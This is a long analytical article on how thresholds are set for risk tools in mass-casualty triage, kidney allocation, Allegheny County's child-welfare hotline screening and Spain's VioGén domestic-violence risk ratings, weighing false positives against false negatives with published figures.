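| Total expected wait for the four critical patients | 600 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Expected survivors if a wait of over one hour is fatal | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Expected survivors if only a wait of over five hours is fatal | 4 of 4 | 3.3 of 4 |

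The total wait is the same under both rules, but under the strict rule one person bears three quarters of it. Which rule saves more lives depends on how fast the injuries kill. If patients die within an hour, the strict rule saves twice as many, because the cautious rule fills the queue with people who could have waited. If they can survive for five hours, the cautious rule saves everyone. Staff can improve on both rules by re-examining waiting patients, since they may correct a mistake before it becomes fatal.

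The bombing data cannot establish how large the effect is in practice. Frykberg compared whole incidents, and some differences between bombings could raise both figures at once. When a building collapses, for example, the injuries may be deadlier and the rescue more chaotic, so more critically injured people may die and staff may also rate more people's injuries as too severe. The 220 bombings in the 1988 paper left an average of only 13 survivors each, too few to overwhelm most large hospitals, so evidence about overloaded hospitals must come from far fewer attacks. The paper also relied on other people's published reports, and doctors may be more likely to write up an unusual disaster than an ordinary one.

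Even so, the direction of the effect is plausible, because it requires only a queue and injuries that get worse with time. The 35 percent target works on ordinary days, but that doesn't justify applying it on the day of a bombing, and the bombings aren't evidence that over-triage is deadly in a hospital with staff to spare.

### Kidneys that leave the queue

Donor kidneys are scarce, so allocating one always affects more than one patient. Pollack and colleagues apply the cost formula to the choice between offering a kidney in the normal order and placing it faster by going out of sequence.

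Their models predict whether a kidney is "early-matchable", meaning that it receives a final acceptance, not just provisional interest, for a patient at position 100 or earlier on the original list. Every other kidney gets the opposite label, even if somebody further down the list accepted it. The position is a patient's rank, not a count of refusals, because transplant programmes can set filters that decline some offers automatically.

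Pollack and colleagues set the cut-off at position 100 in advance and then checked whether it made sense. About 90 percent of the kidneys that were eventually accepted had been accepted by that point. Kidneys not accepted by then had a 58 percent chance of being discarded, compared with 20 percent for kidneys at the start of the list. The label is still only a proxy for discard, since roughly four in ten kidneys that pass position 100 are not discarded.

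Leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal queue is an error if it spoils before anyone accepts it, as it may. This harms a patient who could have had the kidney, though nobody can say who that would have been. The opposite error is to divert a kidney that would soon have been accepted, which passes over patients who were entitled to an offer. Pollack and colleagues call the first error a false positive because they treat early acceptance as the positive result. It is a false negative in the terms used for the hotline, where the positive result is the feared outcome.

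One study of kidney placement assigns a cost of 1 to leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and a cost of β to a needless diversion. A kidney stays in the queue if its probability of early acceptance is at least 1 ÷ (1 + β). The study calculates results for seven values of β.

| Cost of a needless diversion (β) | Lowest chance of early acceptance at which a kidney stays in the queue | Needless diversions as bad as one hard-to-place kidney left in the queue |
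|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.11 |

The main results use a β of 0.5, which gives a threshold of two thirds. Pollack and colleagues explain what this β means, but they do not derive it from the views of patients or transplant staff, and they leave the study of people's preferences to future research. Reporting the whole grid is a good substitute for now, because a reader with a different β can see what it would change.

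The choice of label affects what β means. If the harm that matters is a discarded kidney, and only 58 percent of hard-to-place kidneys are discarded, then a β of 0.5 treats one discard as about as bad as 3.4 needless diversions, rather than two. This assumes that faster placement would save every kidney that would otherwise be discarded. If it saved half of them, the figure would be nearly seven. Someone who accepts two to one might reject seven to one, so anyone consulting patients about β should frame the question in terms of discards.

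Among kidneys that were not of the poorest quality, the strongest model at the chosen threshold found 485 more hard-to-place kidneys than a simpler rule based on a standard quality score, and needlessly diverted 1,111 fewer. Replacing the rule with the model would therefore reduce both errors, so neither group of patients would be made worse off to benefit the other.

### When the system defers to people

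The strongest model is hard to interpret, so Pollack and colleagues built a second system from two simpler models with readable rules. A rule might cover kidneys with a good quality score but signs of scarring. For each rule, the system calculates a 99 percent confidence interval for the share of such kidneys that are accepted early. A model abstains if this interval includes the threshold of two thirds.

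The two models agreed on 79.4 percent of the 21,574 test kidneys. For another 14.2 percent, one model made a recommendation while the other abstained, and the system followed the recommendation. It deferred the remaining 1,393 kidneys to a person because both models abstained on 1,043 and gave opposite answers on 350. In one deferred group, the interval ran from 49 to 71 percent. If β were 2, the threshold would be 33 percent, below the whole interval, and the same evidence would clearly favour the normal queue. Whether a case is too uncertain for a machine therefore depends on the value judgement used to set β as well as on the data.

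Deferring in this way leaves some of the hardest cases to the system. The intervals measure uncertainty about a group's average, which can be small even when the individual kidneys in the group are hard to predict. In one group that the system would divert, the share finding an early taker was between 50 and 66 percent. Most of those diversions would probably be needless, but the system makes them because it counts a needless diversion as half as bad as the opposite error. When only the decision-tree model made a recommendation, the system was right 56.5 percent of the time. Requiring both models to agree would avoid such decisions, but would raise the share of kidneys that people must review from 6.5 to 20.6 percent.

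The study used the strongest model in place of human reviewers, so it did not test what those reviewers would do. The model was right about 70 percent of the deferred kidneys. Transplant staff might do better because they know things the records omit, or worse because they have to decide quickly.

Training on past decisions may also lead the system to repeat surgeons' mistakes. Pollack and colleagues had a language-model agent compare 113 of the system's rules with medical research. It suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Those eight would all have taken kidneys out of the queue, and six concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Surgeons have often refused such kidneys, but recent studies suggest that many of them work well after transplantation. A model trained on those refusals predicts more of them and recommends bypassing the queue, when it might be better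 to persuade surgeons to accept the kidneys. Doctors have not yet checked the agent's suggestions.

The system also doesn't decide who receives a diverted kidney. Pollack and colleagues cite research showing socioeconomic differences among people who receive kidneys out of sequence. A patient might accept a rule that sometimes passes them over if it also gives them a fair chance of a kidney that would otherwise go to waste. They would have much less reason to accept it if diverted kidneys kept going to better-off patients.

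## How was the threshold for investigating families set in Allegheny County?

Over-triage mostly wastes a hospital's time and money, whereas a needless investigation burdens a family. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate. The tool gives a risk score to reports of possible neglect that reach the county's hotline. When the score is high enough, the county investigates unless a supervisor decides otherwise. The developers published how they chose the cut-off, along with enough figures to estimate the effect of a different one.

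### What the score predicts

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect, so the score cannot affect whether those are investigated. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate the remaining reports, which involve matters such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use and made up 83 percent of the total in 2015. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), staff could already look up a family's records from many public agencies but had little guidance on how to use them. They also almost never learned what happened to the children afterwards, so they had little chance to improve.

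A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the first version. Its methodology report is in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The team used 76,964 records from 2010 to 2014, each about one child in one report. It tested more than 800 variables and kept 112, including ones on earlier reports, welfare benefits, juvenile probation and treatment for mental illness or addiction.

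One model estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Another estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again if the county did not investigate. Later versions use only the foster care model, because people may report a family repeatedly for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect.

The tool converts each child's probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score originally covered 5 percent of the children in the historical data, so a 20 means that a child ranks among the riskiest 5 percent. Courts removed fewer than half of the children who scored 20, so even the highest score does not mean that removal is likely.

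The developers chose a two-year forecast because screeners were already judging whether a child was in immediate danger. *AI Mismatches* (2025) highlights the difference between what the model predicts and what the staff are looking for. The county taught its screeners that the score reflects a family's history and contains no information about the current allegation. A low score is therefore no reason to ignore a credible report that a toddler is home alone.

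On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". As recently as April 2024, the county described the predicted outcome as safety problems so serious that a judge would order the child's removal. Removal is a decision by officials, so predicting it is different from predicting harm. Unless the county has retrained the model on a different outcome, the older description is more accurate.

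### Choosing the cut-off

The developers called any threshold for acting on a risk of harm "admittedly normative and context-specific". They used only the foster care model for the mandatory screen-in and set the cut-off "to capture as many of the Act 33 children as possible". Act 33 events are cases in which maltreatment kills or critically injures a child. The developers tested the cut-off against these events because the county's leaders gave such cases the highest priority.

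Taken literally, that aim would require investigating everyone. The developers stopped at about a quarter of referrals without explaining why. They also did not say how many needless investigations they would accept to find one endangered child, but their figures for the four risk groups give some information about that trade-off.

| Risk group | Share of referrals | Placed in foster care within two years | Placed, per 1,000 referrals | Not placed, per 1,000 referrals | Share of Act 33 events | Already investigated before the tool |
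|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 4 | 196 | 6% | 24% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 12 | 268 | 15% | 36% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 24 | 246 | 30% | 49% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 22.3% | 54 | 186 | 49% | 75% |

Of every 1,000 referrals, the cut-off flags 240. About 54 of these end in foster care within two years and 186 do not, or 3.5 for each one that does. Making investigation mandatory for the high group too would flag another 270 referrals, of which about 24 end in foster care and 246 do not, or about 10 for each one that does. It would also raise the share of all Act 33 events that fall in the mandatory group from 49 to 79 percent. By leaving the high group to staff discretion, the county acted as if one more placement was not worth flagging about ten more families whose children would stay at home.

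This estimate is rough. The developers defined the high group partly by the chance of another report, so it doesn't consist exactly of the families with the next-highest risk of foster care. Lowering the cut-off on the foster care score alone would probably have found more placements for the same number of flags. Staff were also investigating many of these families anyway. If they had followed every flag, the mandatory rule would have added only about 60 investigations per 1,000 referrals, and extending it to the high group would have added about 138 more.

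The trade-off looks very different if only deaths and near-deaths (Act 33 events) count. Because about one referral in 1,000 involves a child with such an event on record, the county flags roughly 490 referrals in the mandatory group for each such child. In the high group, it would flag about 900.

Even those figures overstate how many injuries and deaths the tool might prevent, because the 123 referrals in the Act 33 analysis include children who were injured before or at the time of the report. In only 18 did the injury or death come more than 50 days later. Half of those 18 scored 15 or more, so at most nine could have reached the mandatory cut-off. The developers acknowledged this and treated the events as a sign of a high-risk family, not as harm the tool would have prevented. But leaders who gave priority to child deaths had very little evidence about deaths that an investigation could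 have prevented when they chose a threshold that would apply to a quarter of all referrals.

The exact cut-off is also unclear. The methodology report refers to the riskiest 25 percent, a 2019 county summary to scores above 18, and later documents to scores of 18 or more.

Improving the model could have achieved more than lowering the threshold, without flagging more families. The developers compared their model with a simple rule that flags any family with at least two referrals in the past year. The rule flagged 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of those led to foster care. When the model flagged the same number, 27 percent of them led to foster care. The developers also tried a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. When each flagged a quarter of referrals, the random forest identified 77 percent of later placements, compared with 58 percent for the model in use.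 However, it would have been harder to explain to staff why the random forest gave a particular family a high score.

### Why foster care is a rough measure of error

The 186 flagged referrals without a placement are not all false positives. An investigation may bring help that makes removal unnecessary, and a child can suffer serious neglect without ever entering foster care. Some of the 54 placements may also be mistakes by caseworkers and judges. A model trained on those decisions treats a wrongful removal as a correct one and learns to flag similar families.

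Whether a child enters foster care also depends on whether anybody investigates. Between 2010 and 2014, 13 percent of the children whom staff screened in entered foster care within two years, compared with 5 percent of those they screened out. Staff probably screened in the more dangerous cases, but an investigator who visits a home also has more opportunity to remove a child from it.

The developers knew that foster care was a substitute for what they wanted to predict. Deaths were too rare to model, and Pennsylvania had no meaningful definition of confirmed maltreatment for this class of report. They therefore compared the scores with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which had treated about a quarter of the 64,371 children in their data. Of the children who had scored 20, the hospital had treated 3.14 percent after a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those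 who never scored above 1. The difference was much smaller for accidental falls, at 5.25 percent compared with 3.79 percent.

This is good evidence that high scores reflect more than contact with public agencies. If the scores merely identified families who often use public hospitals, the two kinds of injury should have shown similar patterns. But the hospital visit could come before or after the report, so the comparison does not test whether the score predicts assaults. About 97 percent of the children with the highest score had no recorded visit for an assault.

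### One score for a whole household

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of a later version of the screening tool. By then the county had two default rules. Under the high-risk protocol, it investigated if any child scored 18 or more and at least one child was under 16, unless a supervisor overrode the default. Under the low-risk protocol, the default was to close the report if every score was 12 or less and every child was at least seven years old.

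The auditors objected to giving a household the score of its highest-scoring child. They imagine a family with children aged five, ten and fifteen, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The report concerns the five-year-old, but the screener sees only a high-risk label for the family.

Using the highest score among a household's children in effect lowers the threshold for larger families. Suppose each child has a 15 percent chance of scoring 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance of being flagged. The real effect is smaller because siblings share parents and records, but another child can raise the household's score and never lower it.

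In the data from 2010 to 2014, the high-risk protocol would have covered 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households. Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children, so family size doesn't explain the gap. The tool sometimes performed worse, and showed larger racial differences, when the auditors measured it by household. The developers had generally reported its accuracy child by child, although screeners make one decision for the whole family.

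Some of the tool's variables can never change in a family's favour. A parent who was once in the county jail is marked permanently, even without a conviction. Juvenile probation records affected 27 percent of Black households and 9 percent of others. When the auditors retrained the model without these variables, its accuracy hardly changed: it ranked a child who later entered foster care above one who did not 73.7 percent of the time, down from 73.9 percent. Yet the share of families with such records that the tool labelled high-risk fell by more than 10 percent. Keeping the variables therefore harmed those families while barely helping the tool identify children at risk.

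The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when they published. The developers' earlier report answers part of the criticism. Staff had to assess every child in a household long before the tool existed, and they told the developers that the label "victim" was somewhat arbitrary. That is a good reason to score all the children, but the screen could still show which child has the high score.

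The developers also recommended leaving race out of the model. The mandatory group was 56 percent Black with race included and 51 percent Black without it. The group chosen without race still contained 49 percent of Act 33 events. The developers warned that other variables, such as criminal justice history, would still carry some of the same information as race.

### The ethical review

Before launching the tool, the county commissioned a review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) accept that a model will misjudge some families at any threshold. They argue that the ethical question is always comparative, because staff without a model must make the same decisions and will also make errors.

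The county had some evidence for that argument. Before it introduced the tool, its staff closed a quarter of the reports in what became the mandatory group and investigated 24 percent of those in the low group, though the county later put the second figure at almost half. But the county was comparing the staff's decisions with the model's own ranking. A screener who closed a report about a high-scoring family may have known that the allegation was trivial, which the score would not show.

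Dare and Gambrill attached conditions to their approval. Experienced staff must be free to use their judgement, and the county must train them to notice evidence that doesn't fit a high score. The county must also monitor the tool and not use it as an excuse to cut resources. Most importantly, the response to a high score should be supportive and no more intrusive than necessary. They contrast the tool with predictive policing, where biased records of past searches lead to more searches. A high score instead leads to a home visit, which can reveal that the family is safe.

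That contrast now looks weaker because Rittenhouse and colleagues, in their separate study of family well-being, found that investigations make parents more likely to go to jail. A response can protect a child and still punish a parent, so the county cannot meet this condition just by intending to help.

According to the methodology report, the reviewers, Dare and Gambrill, belonged to the group of researchers that submitted the winning proposal for the project. They were therefore reviewing their partners' work, although the county calls the review independent. This connection does not by itself make their arguments wrong.

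### How screeners use the score

A mandatory flag makes investigation the default, but a supervisor makes the decision after a screener's recommendation. The county records and reviews any override. In the tool's first two years, staff followed 61 percent of the flags, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). At that rate, about 146 of the 240 flagged referrals in every 1,000 lead to an investigation and 94 do not. Another early study, by Chouldechova and colleagues in 2018, found a lower override rate, of about a quarter.

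Staff can override the low-risk default more easily than the high-risk one. Closing a report under the high-risk protocol requires a supervisor's explicit approval, which gives staff who want to avoid extra work a reason to investigate. Investigating a report under the low-risk protocol requires no such approval. The county has also raised the cut-off for the low-risk protocol. From late 2018 the protocol covered scores under 10 in families whose children were all over 11. In October 2019 the county extended it to scores of 12 or less and children as young as seven, which made closing the report the default for more families.

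A county review, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), describes several studies of the screeners. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a fault that had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, better than the wrong ones on their screens, so they were evidently using other information too. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed screeners who did not know which data the tool used. Some reran it with slightly different details to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

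More recent evidence suggests that most scores have little effect on caseworkers' decisions. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance on old records and lack of context, and they seldom changed their decision. They did not object to such tools in principle. If screeners in Allegheny behave similarly, the score matters mainly at the ends of the scale, which is also where the county placed its defaults.

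### Did both kinds of error fall?

The county commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool. Their first study compared about 31,000 children whose families were reported to the hotline in roughly the 18 months before the tool with about 34,000 in the 18 months after its full introduction. The overall rate of investigation did not rise, but a larger share of investigations led the county to open a case for services or was followed by a new report within two months. This suggests staff were choosing families with greater needs.

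New reports about children whom staff screened out did not become rarer, and among those aged four to six they became slightly more common. The county stopped requiring a preliminary home visit for that age group when it introduced the tool, so the tool may not have caused the increase. The full evaluation, published in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), concluded that the tool and the policies around it "may have slightly decreased accuracy" on one measure.

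The second study covered a later version of the tool and ran from October 2019 to March 2021. The chance of an investigation rose by two percentage points. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) attributes the rise to children under the high-risk protocol. Low-risk families became less likely to be investigated.

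But the share of investigations that led to an open case fell by eight percentage points, or 20 percent. It fell by 18.4 percent among the abuse reports that the score cannot affect, so other changes in the county probably explain most of the drop. The pandemic also overlapped with this period, which makes comparisons with 2015 and 2016 less reliable.

Rittenhouse and colleagues examined both kinds of error among reports from 2010 to 2019. They counted a false negative when staff closed a report and a child entered foster care within six months. They defined a false positive in two ways, first as an investigation that did not lead to a foster care placement within six months, and second as an investigation that confirmed no allegation.

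| Per 1,000 reports | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, then foster care within six months | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Investigated, no foster care within six months | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, no allegation confirmed | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Both kinds of error fell for both groups, so over the whole range of scores the county did not have to choose between missed children and needless investigations. A general trend is unlikely to explain the fall in false positives, because they rose among abuse reports, where the county does not use the tool. The same check is not possible for false negatives, because the county never closes an abuse report at this stage.

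Among the highest-scoring families, those above the cut-off, the county missed fewer endangered children but carried out more investigations that were not followed by a foster care placement, at least on the foster care measure. Among families with lower scores, such investigations fell and misses hardly changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that children of both races were better off overall, since missing a case of severe maltreatment is very harmful and a high-scoring family may benefit from a visit even if the children stay at home.

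They also concede that nobody knows the full harms and benefits of an investigation. They see no reason why one should hurt a high-scoring family more than another, but a plausible reason is that families above the cut-off have often been investigated before, since past contact with the agency raises the score.

The tool also narrowed the racial gap in decisions. Before 2016, reports about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the tool arrived, and by 6.0 points among the highest-scoring families. The overall gap later widened again, but the improvement among the highest-scoring families lasted. A comparison with abuse reports suggests that the gap in removals within three months also fell, by 1.7 points, though this evidence is weaker.

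The narrower gap is consistent with the ACLU's figures because the two analyses measured different things. The auditors compared how often the tool labels Black and other families high-risk, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff decisions made with the tool to those made without it. Decisions can be less unequal with the tool than without it even if its labels are very unequal. The gap narrowed partly because the county began to investigate more high-risk white families, which helps the children in danger among them but doesn't spare Black families needless investigations.

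Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), a summary of the second Stanford study, also reports smaller racial gaps. Of its three main estimates, only the one for open cases was statistically significant. The Stanford researchers worked under contract to the county but had not built the tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who wrote the 2026 paper with a third author, had built it. They disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a data analytics company.

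### A Colorado trial without a cut-off

The strongest evidence that a score can protect children comes from a Colorado county that set no threshold. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there (N = 4,681) of a tool similar to Allegheny's, also built by Vaithianathan and colleagues. Each weekday morning, teams of about six social workers decided which new reports to investigate. For a random subset of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20, but they did not have to act on it. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of those decisions.

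Access to the score reduced children's later hospital visits for injuries by six percentage points, or 29 percent, while the share of families under investigation stayed the same. According to the teams' notes, with the score available they paid more attention to what was new in the allegation, to every child in the household and to who had custody. They did not simply send investigators to the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool summarised the family's history, which left the teams more time for the facts it did not cover.

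They also estimated what would have happened if the county had required an investigation above a certain score, and concluded that such a rule was unlikely to help. Among the children with high scores, the teams could already recognise many who would come to little harm. Following the algorithm alone looked no better than combining it with human judgement, though the estimates were imprecise.

The Colorado finding seems to conflict with the results from Allegheny, where much of the improvement came from the mandatory flag. Working conditions may explain part of the difference. Allegheny's intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, while the Colorado teams discussed each family together. A default may be more useful where individual screeners are inconsistent or rushed. The Colorado trial also measured injuries that doctors recorded, while the Allegheny studies mostly measured decisions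 by the agency and the courts. Grimon and Mills only simulated a mandatory cut-off, so a trial that randomly assigned one could still prove them wrong.

This trial also had links to the developers. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein led the research programme it belonged to, and Grimon and Mills thank Vaithianathan and her research centre for their support. Random assignment and a preregistered plan limit how much these links could have influenced the result, so the trial deserves more weight than the before-and-after studies.

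### What a needless investigation costs

The developers wrote that an investigation has "some potentially deleterious effects on families" and that society should want fewer investigations, all else being equal. They did not estimate how large those effects were. The later evaluations counted investigations, open cases, removals, new reports and injuries, but did not measure parents' distress or families' fear of asking for help afterwards. The county therefore lacks a measure of how much its investigations harmed the families it investigated without a placement, although it knows how many there were.

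Rittenhouse and colleagues found fewer injuries in families just above the high-risk cut-off than in those just below it. The difference was similar for boys and girls, and across races and ages. It seems to have come from the investigation itself, not from the removals or jail terms that sometimes followed. Because the difference is an average, we can't tell from it how an investigation affects a child who was safe from the start.

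An older study, however, Campbell, Cook and colleagues' *Household, family, and child risk factors after an investigation* (2010), found no relative improvement in common risk factors that services might have changed. According to Trocmé's *Missed opportunity in addressing child and family risk factors following CPS investigations?*, the study compared 164 children investigated between the ages of four and eight with 431 from similar backgrounds who had not been investigated. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so hidden differences could have obscured a real benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an investigation brings useful help just because a family needs it.

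Stapleton and colleagues asked 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, about such models in 2022. Most responses were negative. Participants feared wider surveillance, wanted affected families to have more say and thought the money would do more good if it went to the families. In its 2024 review, the county replied that many of these concerns did not appear justified, partly because the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That reply addresses the claim that the tool increases racial disparities, but not a parent's objection to being investigated because of an old record.

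*AI Mismatches* compares the screening tool with Hello Baby, another model the county runs, which has much milder consequences. Hello Baby sorts families into three tiers of support and offers help before anybody has reported a problem. If it wrongly places a family in the top tier, the family receives an offer it didn't need, so even a moderately accurate model can be useful for this purpose.

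## How do police set risk levels for domestic violence, and with what results?

Allegheny County's score informs one decision, whether to investigate a family. Police in most of Spain use a score to choose between several levels of protection for a woman who has reported a partner or ex-partner, so they need several thresholds. Their system, VioGén, started in July 2007 and estimates how likely the same man is to attack her again. Catalonia and the Basque Country run their own systems.

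### From 35 answers to a level of protection

An officer marks each of 35 indicators as present or absent. *Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, 2021) groups the indicators under the history of violence in the relationship, the man, the woman's vulnerability, any children, and aggravating circumstances such as her own sense of danger. Software converts the answers into a risk level, which the officer can raise. Police later repeat the assessment with a second form.

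The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes how police responded to the upper risk levels in early 2025. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) gives the interior ministry's count of active cases at the end of October 2026.

| Risk level | Police response | Active cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The lightest set of mandatory measures | 89,541 (83.7%) |
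| Medium | Follow-up by a named officer within 30 days | 16,405 (15.3%) |
| High | Follow-up within a week, possibly an escort | 1,026 (0.96%) |
| Extreme | Round-the-clock protection until the risk falls | 20 (0.02%) |

According to the BBC, a 2014 study found that officers in Spain accepted VioGén's rating 95 percent of the time, and critics say police have handed the decision to an algorithm. In Allegheny, staff followed only 61 percent of the mandatory flags. The Spanish officers may not be deferring blindly, since those who fill in the form can influence the rating through their answers. But if officers rarely depart from the rating, whoever sets the cut-offs largely decides how much protection each woman gets.

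The current version, VioGén 2, operates under a protocol from 2025. The interior ministry's bulletin *Datos estadísticos* (2026) lists four risk levels, each with mandatory measures. The old system had a fifth, "negligible", below "low". VioGén 2 also gives each woman a personal safety plan and sends automatic notifications when something happens that could endanger her. Some complex cases now get a period of special supervision before police close them.

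### Who bears a wrong rating?

In January 2025, Lina told police in Benalmádena, Spain, that her ex-partner was threatening her. They rated her risk as medium, and a judge refused her request for a restraining order. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, which her ex-partner had allegedly entered with his own key. Police would have followed up within a week if they had rated her risk as high, but a medium rating allowed them 30 days, and Lina died before then. Nobody can know whether an earlier follow-up would have saved her.

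A wrongly high rating affects a man less directly, because police cannot impose a restraining order or an electronic tag. Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in the Málaga court that handles such cases, told the BBC that an order requires evidence of a crime as well as serious danger, and that VioGén is only one thing she considers. She sometimes grants an order when the rating is low and sometimes sees no danger when it is high. Spain's equality ministry counted 4,388 active tracking devices in partner violence cases at the end of July (Ministerio de Igualdad, 2026), almost four times the number of cases police rated high or extreme, although the device count covers the whole country. Judges evidently restrict many men whose cases have lower ratings.

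The rating can still influence a court case. When the answers suggest a raised chance of very serious or lethal violence, the system labels the case as one of "special relevance" and adds a note to the police file recommending that forensic experts assess the case. A judge who reads the note learns that software has linked the defendant with lethal violence, and may give this more weight than the evidence supports.

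False positives can also harm women. Elia describes a procedure called Protocolo Cero, which lets police take preventive steps when a woman may be unprotected but doesn't want to report the man. Some of these women are too frightened to ask for help and will benefit. Others may have good reason to think a police visit will provoke him, or may depend on his income. If such a woman was already safe, she goes through an intervention she tried to avoid and gains nothing.

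Guarding women around the clock takes police time away from other victims. If each officer works 37.5 hours a week, guarding one woman takes four to five officers, and guarding the 20 women at extreme risk takes about 90. Giving the 1,026 women at high risk the same protection would take about 4,600 more officers, some of whom would have to come from the units that check on everyone else.

### How well does the general scale predict another assault?

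López-Ossorio and colleagues report that the general scale had a sensitivity of 82 percent and a specificity of 34 percent. About 15 percent of women in Spain who report partner violence suffer it again within a year. Out of 1,000 women who report, the scale would therefore flag 123 of the 150 who would suffer more violence and 561 of the 850 who would not. This gives a positive predictive value of about 18 percent, though the developers report 17 percent.

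These figures probably describe the boundary between "negligible" and the levels above it. About 8 percent of the women below the cut-off suffered further violence, which matches the error rate the developers give for the lowest risk level. Of the women rated high or extreme, about 54 percent suffered further violence.

On that reading, abolishing the "negligible" level removed the lowest threshold. For every 1,000 reports, this extended the minimum protection to another 316 women, of whom 27 would suffer further violence and 289 would not, a ratio of about one to 11. The extension seems easy to justify if the minimum protection is an occasional call from an officer, but much harder if those calls leave less time for women at higher risk.

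The scale does not distinguish well between women who will suffer further violence and women who will not. Given one of each, it scores the first higher about 64 percent of the time, while the comparable figure for Allegheny's foster care tool was about 74 percent. Police protection may explain part of the gap because, as in Greater Manchester, some of the apparent false positives may be women whom police protected successfully. The developers also make this point.

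### Why is almost every homicide flag a false positive?

The general scale was nearly useless for predicting killings. In the developers' test, it had a 54 percent chance of ranking a woman who was killed above one who was not, which is not statistically different from chance. Adjusting it to predict homicide better made it worse at predicting repeat assaults, so the developers built a second scale for homicide from the same 35 answers. Police have used the two together since March 2019. If the homicide scale gives a worrying result, the system can raise a woman's overall risk level.

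The homicide scale adds up points for 13 of the indicators. Suicide threats by the man add 8.1 points, his money or work problems 6.3, controlling behaviour 1.7 and extreme jealousy 1.5. A total of up to 3.2 is low risk, up to 12.9 is medium, and anything higher is high. A man who is controlling and extremely jealous but has none of the other indicators scores 3.2, which is still low. If he also threatens suicide, his risk level rises to medium, and if he has money problems too, it rises to high. The total isn't a probability, so the cost formula can't be applied to it directly.

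López-Ossorio and colleagues say they valued sensitivity over specificity because they wanted to miss as few killings as possible, but they did not publish a ratio for weighing missed killings against false alarms. They also wanted to avoid overstretching the police. If medium and high scores both count as a flag, sensitivity is 84 percent and specificity is 60 percent. The positive predictive value is 19 percent, which could be misread as meaning that about one flagged woman in five would be killed.

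That figure depends on how the developers built their sample. Because killings are so rare, they collected 159 from more than 12 years and compared them with 2,000 ordinary reports from three months of 2016. In the part they used for validation, one woman in ten had been killed. The real base rate is far lower. According to the official figures that Elia cites, men had killed 47 female partners or ex-partners in 2026 by 23 November, and 13 of those women had reported their killers. VioGén had 106,992 active cases, so about one woman in 8,200 with a police file was killed.

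| | Developers' validation sample | Active cases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 623 | 106,992 |
| Killed | 63 | 13 |
| Killed, with a flag | 53 | 11 |
| Killed, without a flag | 10 | 2 |
| Not killed, with a flag | 221 | about 42,800 |
| Positive predictive value | 19% | 0.026% |

With the same sensitivity and specificity, about one flag in 3,900 would be followed by a killing. The estimate is rough. Baena (2026), in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*, notes that VioGén's counts leave out Catalonia and the Basque Country, whereas the deaths come from all of Spain, so the true rate may be even lower. It could also be higher, because the year was not over and police protection had probably prevented some killings. But even if protection had prevented nine killings out of ten, so that 130 women would have died without it, only about one flag in 390 would have been correct.

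The system's actual flags lead to a similar conclusion. In October 2026, 14,037 active cases had the "special relevance" label. Even if all 13 of the women killed had been among them, there would have been one killing for about every 1,080 labels. The label also covers very serious violence that a woman survives, so many more of the labels may have been justified. The ministry's bulletin counts cases by level and region but doesn't track what happened to the women, so it can't be used to tell how many were.

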